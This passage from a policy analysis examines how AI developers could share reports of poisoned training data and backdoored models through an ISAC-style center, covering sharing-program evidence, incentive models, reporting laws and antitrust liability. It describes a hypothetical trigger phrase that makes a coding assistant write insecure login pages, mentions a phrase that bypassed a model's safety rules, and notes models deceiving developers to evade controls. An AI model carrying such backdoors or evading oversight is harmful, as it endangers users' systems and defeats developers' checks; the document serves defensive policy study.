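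Companies have different customers and watch different regions, so their lists overlap less than random samples would, and the true coverage is probably better than 6%. Each list is still a small sample, however, so a company that receives both may remain exposed to most of what an attacker does.

Results were more encouraging for a group of about 4,000 volunteers who pooled reports of harmful websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that existing security services had already identified 58.4% of all the domains when the group listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers therefore added most where the threat was new and of particular interest to them. A group devoted to poisoned models might have the same advantage.

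New entries can also be mistakes, however, because a harmless website that somebody reports in error won't be on anyone else's list either.

In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined speed and accuracy on a much larger scale. They collected everything that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023 in STIX, the standard format that Soltra used. After they removed duplicates, about 6 million of the 10 million items were left, an average of 2,063 new items a day. A testing institute was registering more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily.

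The sources shared about 72% of web addresses by the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a popular service that scans files and addresses. They shared files much more slowly, as the researchers showed with the Mirai attack, which hijacked internet-connected devices, and the WannaCry attack, which locked up computers and demanded payment. The table gives the number of days between a sample's first appearance on VirusTotal and its appearance in the shared data. Only two of the ten sources had the original samples.

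| Source | Mirai, first sample | Mirai, variants | WannaCry, first sample | WannaCry, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlienVault OTX | 55 | 10 | 96 | 30 |
| IBM X-Force Exchange | 43 | 30 | 109 | 50 |

The figures for variants are averages over 100 samples from each source. A company relying on one of these feeds to block the original WannaCry file would have waited a very long time, though defenders didn't take three months to learn of WannaCry, which was in the news immediately. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours.

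The quality was also uneven. About 19% of the entries naming an attacker contained incorrect information. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that a security tool could use to detect the attack, and more than half described the threat in prose, so someone had to read them and extract the useful parts. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of commercial and public feeds, also found significant limitations.

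Jin and colleagues could study only public sources. They excluded 19 services because those were closed communities or charged for access, and ISACs usually work the same way. A center with paid analysts may well share better information than a free website, but its members can't easily prove that to outsiders because the center keeps its reports confidential.

### The government's automated feed

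CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program (AIS) has the longest public record of any large sharing scheme because the 2015 sharing law requires regular audits. The program started in 2016 and is free for participants. A company or agency connects its systems to the government's and can then send and receive indicators in real time.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). The count of indicators includes defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

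| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that auditors, in an earlier audit, partly blamed falling participation on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

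The number of indicators depended mostly on one contributor at a time. It fell sharply in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped participating. According to The Record, the agency had unspecified security concerns. The number recovered in 2024 because a single cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The official total probably counts many indicators twice, because it adds the collections and the company contributed more than 4 million to each.

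The number of indicators peaked in 2020, but CISA was making only limited progress on the quality of the information at the time, according to DHS OIG (2022). Participants later told CISA that the volume was less of a problem than the difficulty of picking out what was relevant to their own sector.

The auditors also asked 135 participants how well the program worked. Ten replied, all private companies, and those the auditors interviewed said it was useful. Participants who answer such a survey are likely to be the ones who use the service, so these replies are weak evidence about the other 125. DHS OIG recommended that CISA weigh the program's costs, about $1 million a month, against its benefits, and CISA set itself a deadline of June 30, 2026.

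Nobody seems to have studied whether AIS participants suffered more break-ins after the collapse in 2022, when 93% of the indicators disappeared. If AIS had been preventing many break-ins, the number should have risen. A study would still have had to deal with unnoticed break-ins, but it would have been fairer than comparing members with non-members, because the participants didn't choose the cut. The audits mainly check compliance with the law, as the Energy Department's did. *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of seven inspectors general, counts sharing as timely if it happens in real time or as fast as operations allow. It counts use as appropriate if an agency applies the information to reducing a threat, whether or not that stops an attack.

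IT-ISAC defends AIS in *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025), arguing that counting direct participants misses thousands of companies that receive the indicators through an ISAC or a security vendor. It also credits AIS with proving that computers could exchange indicators at scale when analysts were still copying them out of spreadsheets. Companies now have many other ways to share, so IT-ISAC doesn't take a decline in one channel as evidence that they are sharing less overall.

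IT-ISAC is right that 87 is a poor estimate of how many companies the program reaches. But companies that receive the indicators don't necessarily use them, and when the supply fell by 93%, companies that receive AIS indicators through an ISAC had fewer to receive too.

IT-ISAC also says sharing should be judged by whether it helps companies reduce their risk, and gives examples. In one, a member found attackers exploiting an unknown software flaw and gave other members the indicators two weeks before the vendor released a fix. In another, a food company noticed odd bank transfers and reported them to its own industry's center. Several other companies had seen something similar, and an IT-ISAC member who looked further uncovered a coordinated fraud against several industries. These examples are anecdotes, like the centers' other success stories, but a count of indicators would leave out the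 fraud case.

### Rare attacks that are hard to confirm

The phishing study gives the best reason to think that reports of poisoned models could be valuable. A take-down company often knew about a site that only its competitor had a contract to remove. Similarly, one developer might find poisoned pages that another is about to train on. A single report could then prevent a lot of harm, even if the center passes on only a few such reports a year.

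But a recipient of raw phishing reports can check them and throw out the mistakes in minutes. A developer can search its training data for a web address almost as quickly, but finding the page there doesn't show that the page is poisoned or that the model learned anything from it. Raw sharing would suit addresses and suspicious text, because a developer loses little by leaving them out of its next training run. An accusation against a finished model needs more checking before it goes to everyone.

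The small overlap between commercial lists suggests that a center shouldn't wait for a second company to report the same thing. If two sellers tracking the same attackers rarely see the same indicators, two developers may rarely notice the same backdoor, so a lack of reports from other developers would be weak evidence against the first report. The center would have to confirm the report by testing the model or data.

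A center would probably list poisoned models more slowly than hoped at first. The public sources took longer to list the original Mirai and WannaCry files than their variants, perhaps because analysts knew what to look for by the time the variants appeared. Confirmed cases of poisoning are so rare that nearly every one would be the first of its kind. A center might also depend on one or two developers with large security teams, much as AIS depended on one contributor, and lose most of its reports if one of them left.

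Figures on harm are also unlikely to settle whether the center works. Suppose the industry suffers four serious poisoning incidents a year and the center prevents half of them. A researcher would need about 11 years of records from before the center opened and another 11 from after to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from luck by the usual statistical standard. This estimate assumes that somebody notices every incident and that attackers don't change their habits in the meantime.

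A center could get an answer much sooner by testing itself the way Galloway and colleagues tested the security companies. With its members' consent, it could place harmless marked text where their data collectors would pick it up, report the text to one member, and record how many of the others found it and how long they took. It could also test the harder part of the job by giving members a model with a planted backdoor and checking whether a report from one member lets the others reproduce the behavior. These tests could reveal within weeks that warnings aren't reaching the people who need them, though they wouldn't show how much harm the center prevents.

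## Why members receive more than they report

A sharing center can pass on only what its members report, and many report nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of companies told nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10% told an ISAC. E-ISAC's members reported about as little in 2019.

Some silent members have nothing to report or no time to write reports. Others free-ride, meaning they benefit from other members' reports but contribute few or none of their own. The work of writing a report and the fear of lawsuits partly explain why members hold back, but Gordon and colleagues found that a company can have a reason to keep quiet even when sharing costs it nothing.

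### Two models of sharing between companies

Gordon and colleagues imagine two companies that each hold data an attacker might damage or steal. Each company spends money on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. If one shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

Suppose two companies would each spend $100 on security if they worked alone. Now suppose each shares half of what it learns, and a dollar of the partner's shared work protects a company as well as a dollar of its own. Each will then spend about $67 and get the equivalent of another $33 from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two thirds of the cost.

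Under other assumptions, sharing can make a company safer or less safe. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 units to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still gains, because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it. Its customers might be worse off, since they would bear much of the harm from a backdoored coding assistant.

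When the companies can choose how much to share, each has a reason to share nothing. If company A shares more, company B can spend less of its own money on security. B then learns less and has less to send back, so A is worse off for having shared more. B can reason the same way about A, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither will share anything without an additional incentive. They also assume that neither company profits when the other suffers a breach. Competitors often would profit, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a further reason not to share.

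Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two competitors decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers buy more from a company whose security they trust, and they trust it more if they know it gets useful information from its competitor. But shared information might also leak and frighten customers away.

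In this model, when one company shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on security. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference from Gordon and colleagues' model to the effect on sales. In Gordon and colleagues' model, security only prevents losses, so a company that gets some protection from its partner has less reason to buy its own. If security also attracts customers, the company has a reason to keep buying it.

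Competition also increases sharing in the model, though most people would expect it to do the opposite. When company A shares information, B's product becomes more attractive and B can charge more for it, which makes it easier for A to keep its own price up. This matters most when the two products are close substitutes and a price war would be most damaging. Large companies share more than small ones, because the same improvement in trust applies to more sales. A company that commits first also shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows the other will follow. These last two results are an argument for one or two of the largest AI developers to announce that they will report poisoned models before anyone else has agreed to.

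The result holds only if sharing increases both companies' sales. If a company loses customers when its competitor shares, the model predicts no sharing. The incentive to share is also weaker if security costs grow with sales, as they do for an AI developer that scans every answer its model gives. Shared information then lets a competitor serve each customer more cheaply and undercut the company that shared it.

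Customers can find out that an AI developer has joined a sharing center, but they can't see what it reports because the center keeps individual reports confidential. A developer could therefore get most of the sales benefit by joining and very little by reporting poisoned models. Gal-Or and Ghose may better explain why AI developers would join a center, while Gordon and colleagues may better explain what they would do as members.

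### A survey of Swiss members

Both papers are theoretical. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) later surveyed the members of a real center in *To share or not to share*. In late 2017, they sent questions to all 424 members of the closed user group of MELANI, Switzerland's national ISAC, and 262 replied. The members were senior security managers from government, banking, energy, health, telecommunications and other fields. No Swiss law required them to share, and the center's staff didn't press them to.

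The researchers asked how often members shared their own knowledge and how often they commented on someone else's warning. Comments mattered because they usually led to a meeting, sometimes over lunch, where members exchanged details. The average member commented somewhere between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

The table shows which beliefs went with more or less sharing, among the 188 members whose answers were complete enough to analyze.

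| Belief | Sharing own knowledge | Commenting on others' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing is slow and laborious | Less | Less |
| Other members will help me in return | More | More |
| I will get money or job security for it | More | No clear link |
| My colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More |
| Sharing will improve my reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

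The link between effort and commenting was statistically the strongest. This is a bad sign for reporting poisoned models, which takes far more work than reporting a malicious file. The expectation of help in return is more encouraging, because it suggests that some members don't behave like the companies in Gordon and colleagues' model.

The survey can't show what causes what. For example, managers who seldom share may find it laborious because they lack practice. The members also described their own behavior, and those who ignored the questionnaire may be the ones who ignore the center. Many respondents worked in different industries and weren't competing with each other, whereas frontier developers are.

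### A game with five developers

A simple game with invented numbers can show how much a center has to do to keep its members reporting honestly. The same reasoning works for other numbers.

Five developers belong to a center. In each round, every developer finds one poisoned dataset and decides whether to report it. A developer that reports loses 5 points, which covers staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other four gains 3. If everyone reports, each developer gains 12 points from the others' reports and loses 5 for its own, a net gain of 7. If no one reports, they all get zero.

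The group does better when every developer reports, but a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 12. Staying silent saves it 5 whatever the others do, so a developer that cares only about its own payoff won't report if the game lasts only one round.

Now suppose that the game goes on indefinitely, and that the center permanently expels any member it catches withholding a report. Let q be the chance of getting caught. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, so that d = 0.9 means that a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 today. Membership is worth 7 a round, and all the future rounds together are worth 7 × d / (1 − d) today. Reporting pays if the 5 saved by silence is no more than the expected loss from expulsion:

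5 ≤ d × q × 7 / (1 − d)

At d = 0.9, future membership is worth 63, so about an 8% chance of getting caught is enough to make reporting worthwhile. At d = 0.5, it is worth only 7, and the chance has to be about 71%. If d is below about 0.42, reporting isn't worthwhile even if detection is certain.

The value of d depends heavily on how often there is something to report. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a d of 0.9 if incidents come once a year, and of about 0.5 if they come every six or seven years. For banks that faced attacks almost every week in 2012, d was even higher than 0.9. Confirmed cases of model poisoning are so rare that d may be closer to 0.5 for AI developers.

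The threat of expulsion also has to be believable. If the center expels a developer that would have reported in future, each remaining member loses 3 a round. A center for frontier developers would also lose credibility without one of the largest, and everyone would know it. Members might prefer to suspend the offender for one round, but at d = 0.9 that deters developers only if the chance of catching them is at least about 79%, and at d = 0.5 even certain detection isn't enough.

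### Catching a developer that stays silent

Moore and Clayton compared two take-down companies' lists to tell which company had known about a phishing site. The same comparison can't be made for backdoored models, because nobody has a list of the backdoors that developers have found in their own models and quietly repaired.

Outsiders also can't tell a developer that hides a backdoor from one that never found it. Suppose a second developer discovers the poisoned "heron ledger" pages, and the center establishes that the first had collected them a year earlier. The first developer can say that it never noticed, and this will often be true. Expelling it for dishonesty might therefore punish a developer that only had a weak security team.

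Punishing developers for concealing backdoors could make matters worse. If they must report every backdoor they find, the easiest way to comply is to run fewer scans, so that they find fewer to report.

A member that hides a backdoor could still get caught if an employee talks, a customer discovers the trigger, or the attacker boasts about it. The center could also use its tests with harmless marked text to see which members report what they find. If it ran these tests every few months, the next round would never be far away, which would raise d as well as q. But a developer loses almost nothing by reporting a harmless test, so a member that reports every test might still keep quiet about a real backdoor in a product it is selling.

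### Remedies a center could try

The next table repeats the calculation from the game with one feature changed at a time. Each figure is the lowest chance of getting caught at which a member does better by reporting.

| Version of the game | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five members, as above | 8% | 71% |
| Three members | 56% | Never pays |
| Ten members | 3% | 23% |
| Five members, with analysts who cut the cost of a report from 5 to 2, and a fee of 3 a round | 3% | 29% |

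**Small membership.** People often recommend small groups because their members know and trust each other. In the game, smaller centers work less well because membership is worth less, so members have less to lose. Small groups help only if they make it much easier to notice when members stay silent or much easier for members to report. They might, since a developer may tell four people something it wouldn't tell 400. The game also overstates the benefits of large centers by assuming that every extra member brings new information and that nothing leaks.

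The Swiss center has hundreds of members, but they exchange details face to face in small groups that they form themselves. An AI-ISAC could likewise send the addresses of poisoned pages to all members and leave discussion of a particular model to the few developers able to test it.

**Contribution tiers.** A center could give more to members that report more. Gordon and colleagues suggest varying the fees or paying subsidies according to how much a company shares. But it is hard to decide what should count. If the center counts reports, members can send trivial ones, and CISA's automated feed is an example of how a large number of indicators can be of little use. An honest developer that finds no backdoor for five years would also drop to the bottom tier.

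It would make more sense to reward work that every member can do, such as searching its data for a page that another member has reported, or trying to reproduce someone else's result. A search that finds nothing would count too. The reward could be a lower fee or more of the analysts' time. It shouldn't be earlier warnings, because the people who use the model of a developer that contributes less did nothing to deserve a delay.

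Gordon and colleagues also work out a more exact scheme. The center charges each member for the losses that the other members suffer, and pays it a fixed sum equal to the losses those other members would expect if everyone shared fully. A member that withholds a warning then pays for the damage, and if everybody shares, the charges and payments cancel out on average. But the center has to know what each breach cost and how likely it was, and nobody could supply those figures for a flaw that a coding assistant may have written into thousands of companies' software.

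**Anonymous submission.** Removing the sender's name makes reporting less risky. Members would probably give up little, since the Swiss survey found no clear link between sharing and the hope of a better reputation. But if even the center doesn't know who sent each report, it can't tell which members haven't reported, and members can't return a favor to someone they can't identify. In the usual ISAC arrangement, the center knows the sender's name but the members don't. This avoids the first problem and could ease the second if the center kept a private record of who had helped.

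Anonymity works better for some reports than for others. Any developer could send a warning about a poisoned web page, but a warning about a backdoor in a particular coding assistant, with details from its training data, almost certainly comes from the company that makes it.

**Paid analysts** are probably the most useful of the four, because they reduce the effort that discouraged the Swiss members. A developer could hand over a suspicious output and a few prompts, and the center's staff would do the testing and write the alert. In the game, analysts who do 3 units of work on each report lower the necessary chance of getting caught from 71% to 29% at d = 0.5, even if members pay for that work through their fees. This is because a developer can avoid the work of a report by keeping quiet, but it owes the fee either way.

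Analysts can't remove the embarrassment or the legal risk, and a developer might not want to give access to its model to people who also work with its competitors.

### When the law requires a report

If members won't report voluntarily, a government can order them to. The three laws in the table already require reports of some incidents or soon will. Under each law, the developer of the "heron ledger" assistant probably wouldn't have to report the backdoor if it hadn't caused any harm.

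| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Companies in critical infrastructure sectors, to CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Not yet in effect; final rule under White House review |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
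| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |

CISA proposed a rule to implement CIRCIA in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text isn't public, and companies have disputed which companies and incidents it should cover, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

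The 2022 act excludes events that threaten a system without compromising it, and the 2024 proposal covered only substantial incidents, such as a serious loss of a system's integrity. Whether a developer has to report a poisoned model could therefore depend on how the poison got in. If an intruder broke into the developer's servers and replaced the weights, the developer might well have to report it. If the developer collected poisoned pages from the public internet, it might not, because nobody broke into its systems. CISA's new voluntary reporting form, which Mascellino describes, includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A poisoned web page doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

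SB 53 is about AI, but it requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and the threshold for these is very high. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a California Assembly committee analysis describes such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A backdoor that disabled a developer's monitoring might qualify, but one that weakens a single company's login pages wouldn't. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't even cover the OpenAI hack, which was an actual break-in with a known victim.

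A report under SB 53 would also give other developers little information they could use. The section that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require a trigger, a web address or anything else that another company could search for. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows that the first summary is due on January 1, 2027, which would be too late for a developer about to train on the same pages.

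The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a backdoor that is still dormant doesn't qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers goes further and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. That might cover an intruder altering the model's weights, but probably not a hobbyist posting poisoned text.

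These laws may grow stricter. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026), and in November the state released its next steps toward mandatory safety standards. A legislature could easily extend the duty to backdoors that haven't yet caused harm.

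Enforcing it would be much harder, because a regulator would find it as hard as a sharing center does to catch a silent developer. In the game at d = 0.5, if the chance of getting caught is only 10%, the threat of expulsion must be combined with a fine of at least 43, almost nine times the cost of a report. Mermoud and colleagues doubt that governments can set such penalties correctly. They also warn that people forced to share may send irrelevant, late or false information that technically complies with the law. Mermoud (2019) argues in *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing* that regulation alone can't solve the free-rider problem.

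A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could require frontier developers to run CRISP-style searches of their training data and answer within a few days when the center asks about a particular page. An inspector could check those answers against the data, which isn't possible with a developer's claim that it never noticed a backdoor. Someone would still have to make the first report voluntarily, but after that the other developers couldn't avoid reporting by not searching their data.

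## Liability and antitrust fears

In the game with five developers, some of the 5 points deducted for a report stood for legal risk. Congress tried to reduce that risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over sharing a warning, but not from lawsuits over selling a backdoored model. The law doesn't mention AI, and it was due to expire on December 11, 2026.

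### What a developer risks by reporting

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant finds the "heron ledger" backdoor and sends its competitors the trigger, the address of the poisoned pages, and a description of the flawed login page. The table lists what might follow.

| Possible consequence | Does the 2015 sharing law remove the risk? |
|---|---|
| An antitrust claim for exchanging information with competitors | Yes, if the information fits the law's definitions |
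| A privacy suit over data in the warning | Yes, if it fits and the developer first removed irrelevant personal details |
| A public-records request for a copy that the developer gave the government | Yes, if it fits |
| A regulator using that copy against the developer | Mostly, though it may inform new security rules |
| A customer's suit over the flawed code | No |
| A shareholders' suit over a fall in the share price | No |
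| Lost contracts | No |

The first four risks come from sharing, and the last three come from the backdoor itself. A law can protect a company from lawsuits over the warning it shares, but customers harmed by the backdoor can still sue.

Reporting can also make it harder for a developer to defend itself against a lawsuit over the backdoor. If the developer warns its competitors on March 1 but keeps selling the assistant until March 20, a customer whose system is breached on March 10 can use the warning to show that the developer knew about the backdoor. Under the 2015 sharing law, giving information to the federal government doesn't waive legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice, but the law has no such provision for information given to competitors.

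Hiding a backdoor is also legally risky, because a jury may judge a developer more harshly for hiding one than for failing to prevent it. But the developer faces that risk only if somebody finds out, and developers can often repair a backdoor without anyone noticing. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against reporting it, as some utilities' lawyers have advised against reporting to E-ISAC, the electricity industry's threat-sharing center.

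Congress could go further and shield developers from liability for the failure itself if they report it promptly. That would probably produce more reports, but it would leave injured customers without compensation and give developers less reason to prevent backdoors. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways, so that reporting would not leave the developer worse off in court.

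### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Before 2015, a company that reported a weakness could expose its trade secrets, attract antitrust scrutiny or face a shareholder suit, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The paper gives the example of the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial-sector sharing group learned of the virus hours before the government did but didn't directly alert the agencies concerned. CNAS doesn't show that legal fears were the reason, however, and the group may have been set up only to warn banks.

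In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the federal antitrust laws, announced that those laws shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The announcement didn't settle the matter, because the agencies can't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later.

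The law lets companies share two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", to protect computer systems. The protection depends on who receives them:

- **Another company, directly or through an ISAC.** Nobody can sue over the sharing or the receipt, and the exchange doesn't violate antitrust law.
- **The Department of Homeland Security, through its designated channels.** These include CISA's automated feed. The sender again gets the shield against lawsuits. The information is also exempt from public-records laws, and there are limits on its use by regulators.
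- **Another federal agency.** The public-records exemption and the limits on regulators still apply, but the shield against lawsuits generally doesn't.

The last of these matters to developers because many of them talk directly to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) lists Commerce as one of seven "appropriate Federal entities" and provides for Homeland Security to pass reports on to them. A developer that wants CAISI to see a warning would be safer sending it through Homeland Security's channel first than handing it to CAISI at a meeting.

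To qualify for the protection, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing. This would take some work for a poisoned model, since the best evidence may be customers' prompts and the model's answers. The law leaves contracts in force, so a developer that bought training data under a confidentiality agreement might need the seller's consent before describing the data. It also doesn't permit competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts, or exchange prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

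### Four items under the law's definitions

An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one, a way to defeat a security control, the harm an incident has caused, or any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Speech that the First Amendment protects doesn't count as a threat.

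A defensive measure is a technique, procedure, signature or other step applied to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. A measure that damages another party's system without permission does not qualify.

No court seems to have applied these definitions to a poisoned model, so a lawyer would have to argue from the wording. The wording is fairly favorable, because a model is software that runs on computers and poisoning is an attack on its integrity.

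**The address of a malicious dataset** probably qualifies as an indicator. There is little doubt if the dataset contains ordinary malware. Text meant to plant a backdoor probably qualifies too, even if the attacker only published it on a web page that the developer's own software then collected, because the definition doesn't require a break-in and no developer authorizes strangers to corrupt its model. The case is weaker when the motive is protest. An artist who alters pictures on a personal website to spoil any model trained on them might have a First Amendment defense, in which case the address might not identify a cybersecurity threat.

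**A trigger phrase** is the clearest case, at least for the coding assistant. "Heron ledger" makes the assistant write login pages that let outsiders in without a password, so the phrase identifies a way to defeat a security control. A filter that removes the phrase from customers' files is a defensive measure. The developer doesn't have to prove that someone planted the backdoor, because a vulnerability counts even if it is accidental.

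The phrase that got past the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 is harder to classify. The law defines security controls as protections for a system and its information. A rule that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon protects people outside the system, so a phrase that defeats it may not count as an indicator.

**A suspicious evaluation result** is harder to classify. The definition of an indicator includes unusual activity that appears to reveal a vulnerability, so the developer doesn't need to be certain. A result showing that a specific prompt produces insecure code nine times out of ten should qualify. A scanner's score with no known trigger is less clearly "necessary" to identify anything, especially if most alarms are false. Sharing a spreadsheet that compares the scores of every developer's models would be even riskier, because it also shows which company has the better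 product. The scanner itself is easier to share, because a technique for detecting suspected vulnerabilities fits the definition of a defensive measure.

**Details of a training process** mostly fall outside both definitions. Another developer doesn't need to know the data mix, training order or model size to search for a poisoned page, and these details are valuable to competitors. One or two might still qualify. For example, if the poisoned pages got past a widely used filter, the filter's weakness is a vulnerability and the correction is a defensive measure. The date of the next training run is probably the worst detail to include, because it comes close to a future competitive plan.

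A center could turn these distinctions into a standard form that members' lawyers approve in advance. The form would have fields for the address, the poisoned text, the trigger, the affected model versions and the steps that reproduce the behavior. An engineer could send a completed form the same day and would need a lawyer's approval only to add other information, such as how the developer selects its data.

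### Whether antitrust law is a real obstacle

Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing antitrust safe harbors don't necessarily cover reports of data poisoning. They want Homeland Security to issue a safe harbor under which details of attacks on AI models wouldn't count as "competitively sensitive business information".

Banerjee and Aarne's argument is too pessimistic about the most useful parts of a report. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 sharing law covers any indicator or defensive measure, as well as help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, even if the kind of attack was unknown in 2015. The poisoned address and the trigger for insecure code both seem to fit, and one developer's help in reproducing another's backdoor might too. Their argument is stronger for training details, bare scanner scores and phrases that only get past safety rules.

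Their remedy is also weaker than it looks. Homeland Security doesn't enforce antitrust law, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that even guidance from the agencies that do wouldn't stop private suits or state-law claims. Only Congress could create a safe harbor that protects developers from both.

Other experts disagree about how far the existing law reaches. Just Security describes it as a law about traditional cybersecurity that doesn't cover the current risks from AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there is a good argument that the law's definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer problems, such as distillation, which means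 copying a competitor's model through its outputs.

They may disagree partly because they are considering different risks. Just Security is mainly concerned with distillation, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Someone who copies a model by asking it millions of questions may only be breaking its terms of service. Poisoning makes a model malfunction, so it is much closer to the attacks Congress had in mind in 2015.

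Even where the law is probably on the developer's side, its lawyers may want more certainty. A plaintiff who wins a federal antitrust case can collect three times the damages. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, but judge most others by examining the facts in detail and weighing the effects on competition. Just Security reports that legal review takes so long that busy researchers may not bother to ask for permission, and that small companies have even fewer lawyers to do it. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance. Getting an opinion from either agency on a particular plan often takes months.

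Just Security considers antitrust fear a central reason that AI developers don't work together more. Its evidence is mostly the companies' public statements and their employees' off-the-record comments. Companies that would rather not help a competitor have an obvious reason to blame the law. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements let members exchange information about vulnerabilities while complying with antitrust law. Three members also share information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Meserole, in testimony that Just Security quotes, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about sharing information on distillation, and had kept them from discussing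 countermeasures.

The same distinction would matter for poisoned data. A center can tell every developer that a hosting site carries poisoned pages, and each can decide whether to stop collecting from it. If the developers agree to stop together, the site could call this a boycott, and the 2015 sharing law expressly doesn't permit boycotts. An agreement to hold back new models until everyone has searched their data would be even riskier, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

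### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Private plaintiffs can act quickly on such an agreement. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

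The suit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down products. A developer that shares the address of a poisoned page doesn't slow anyone's product, so the suit has little bearing on whether such a warning is legal. But the plaintiffs built their case on public statements and didn't wait for a regulator, which may make lawyers who read about it more nervous about any conversation between competitors that is described as being about safety.

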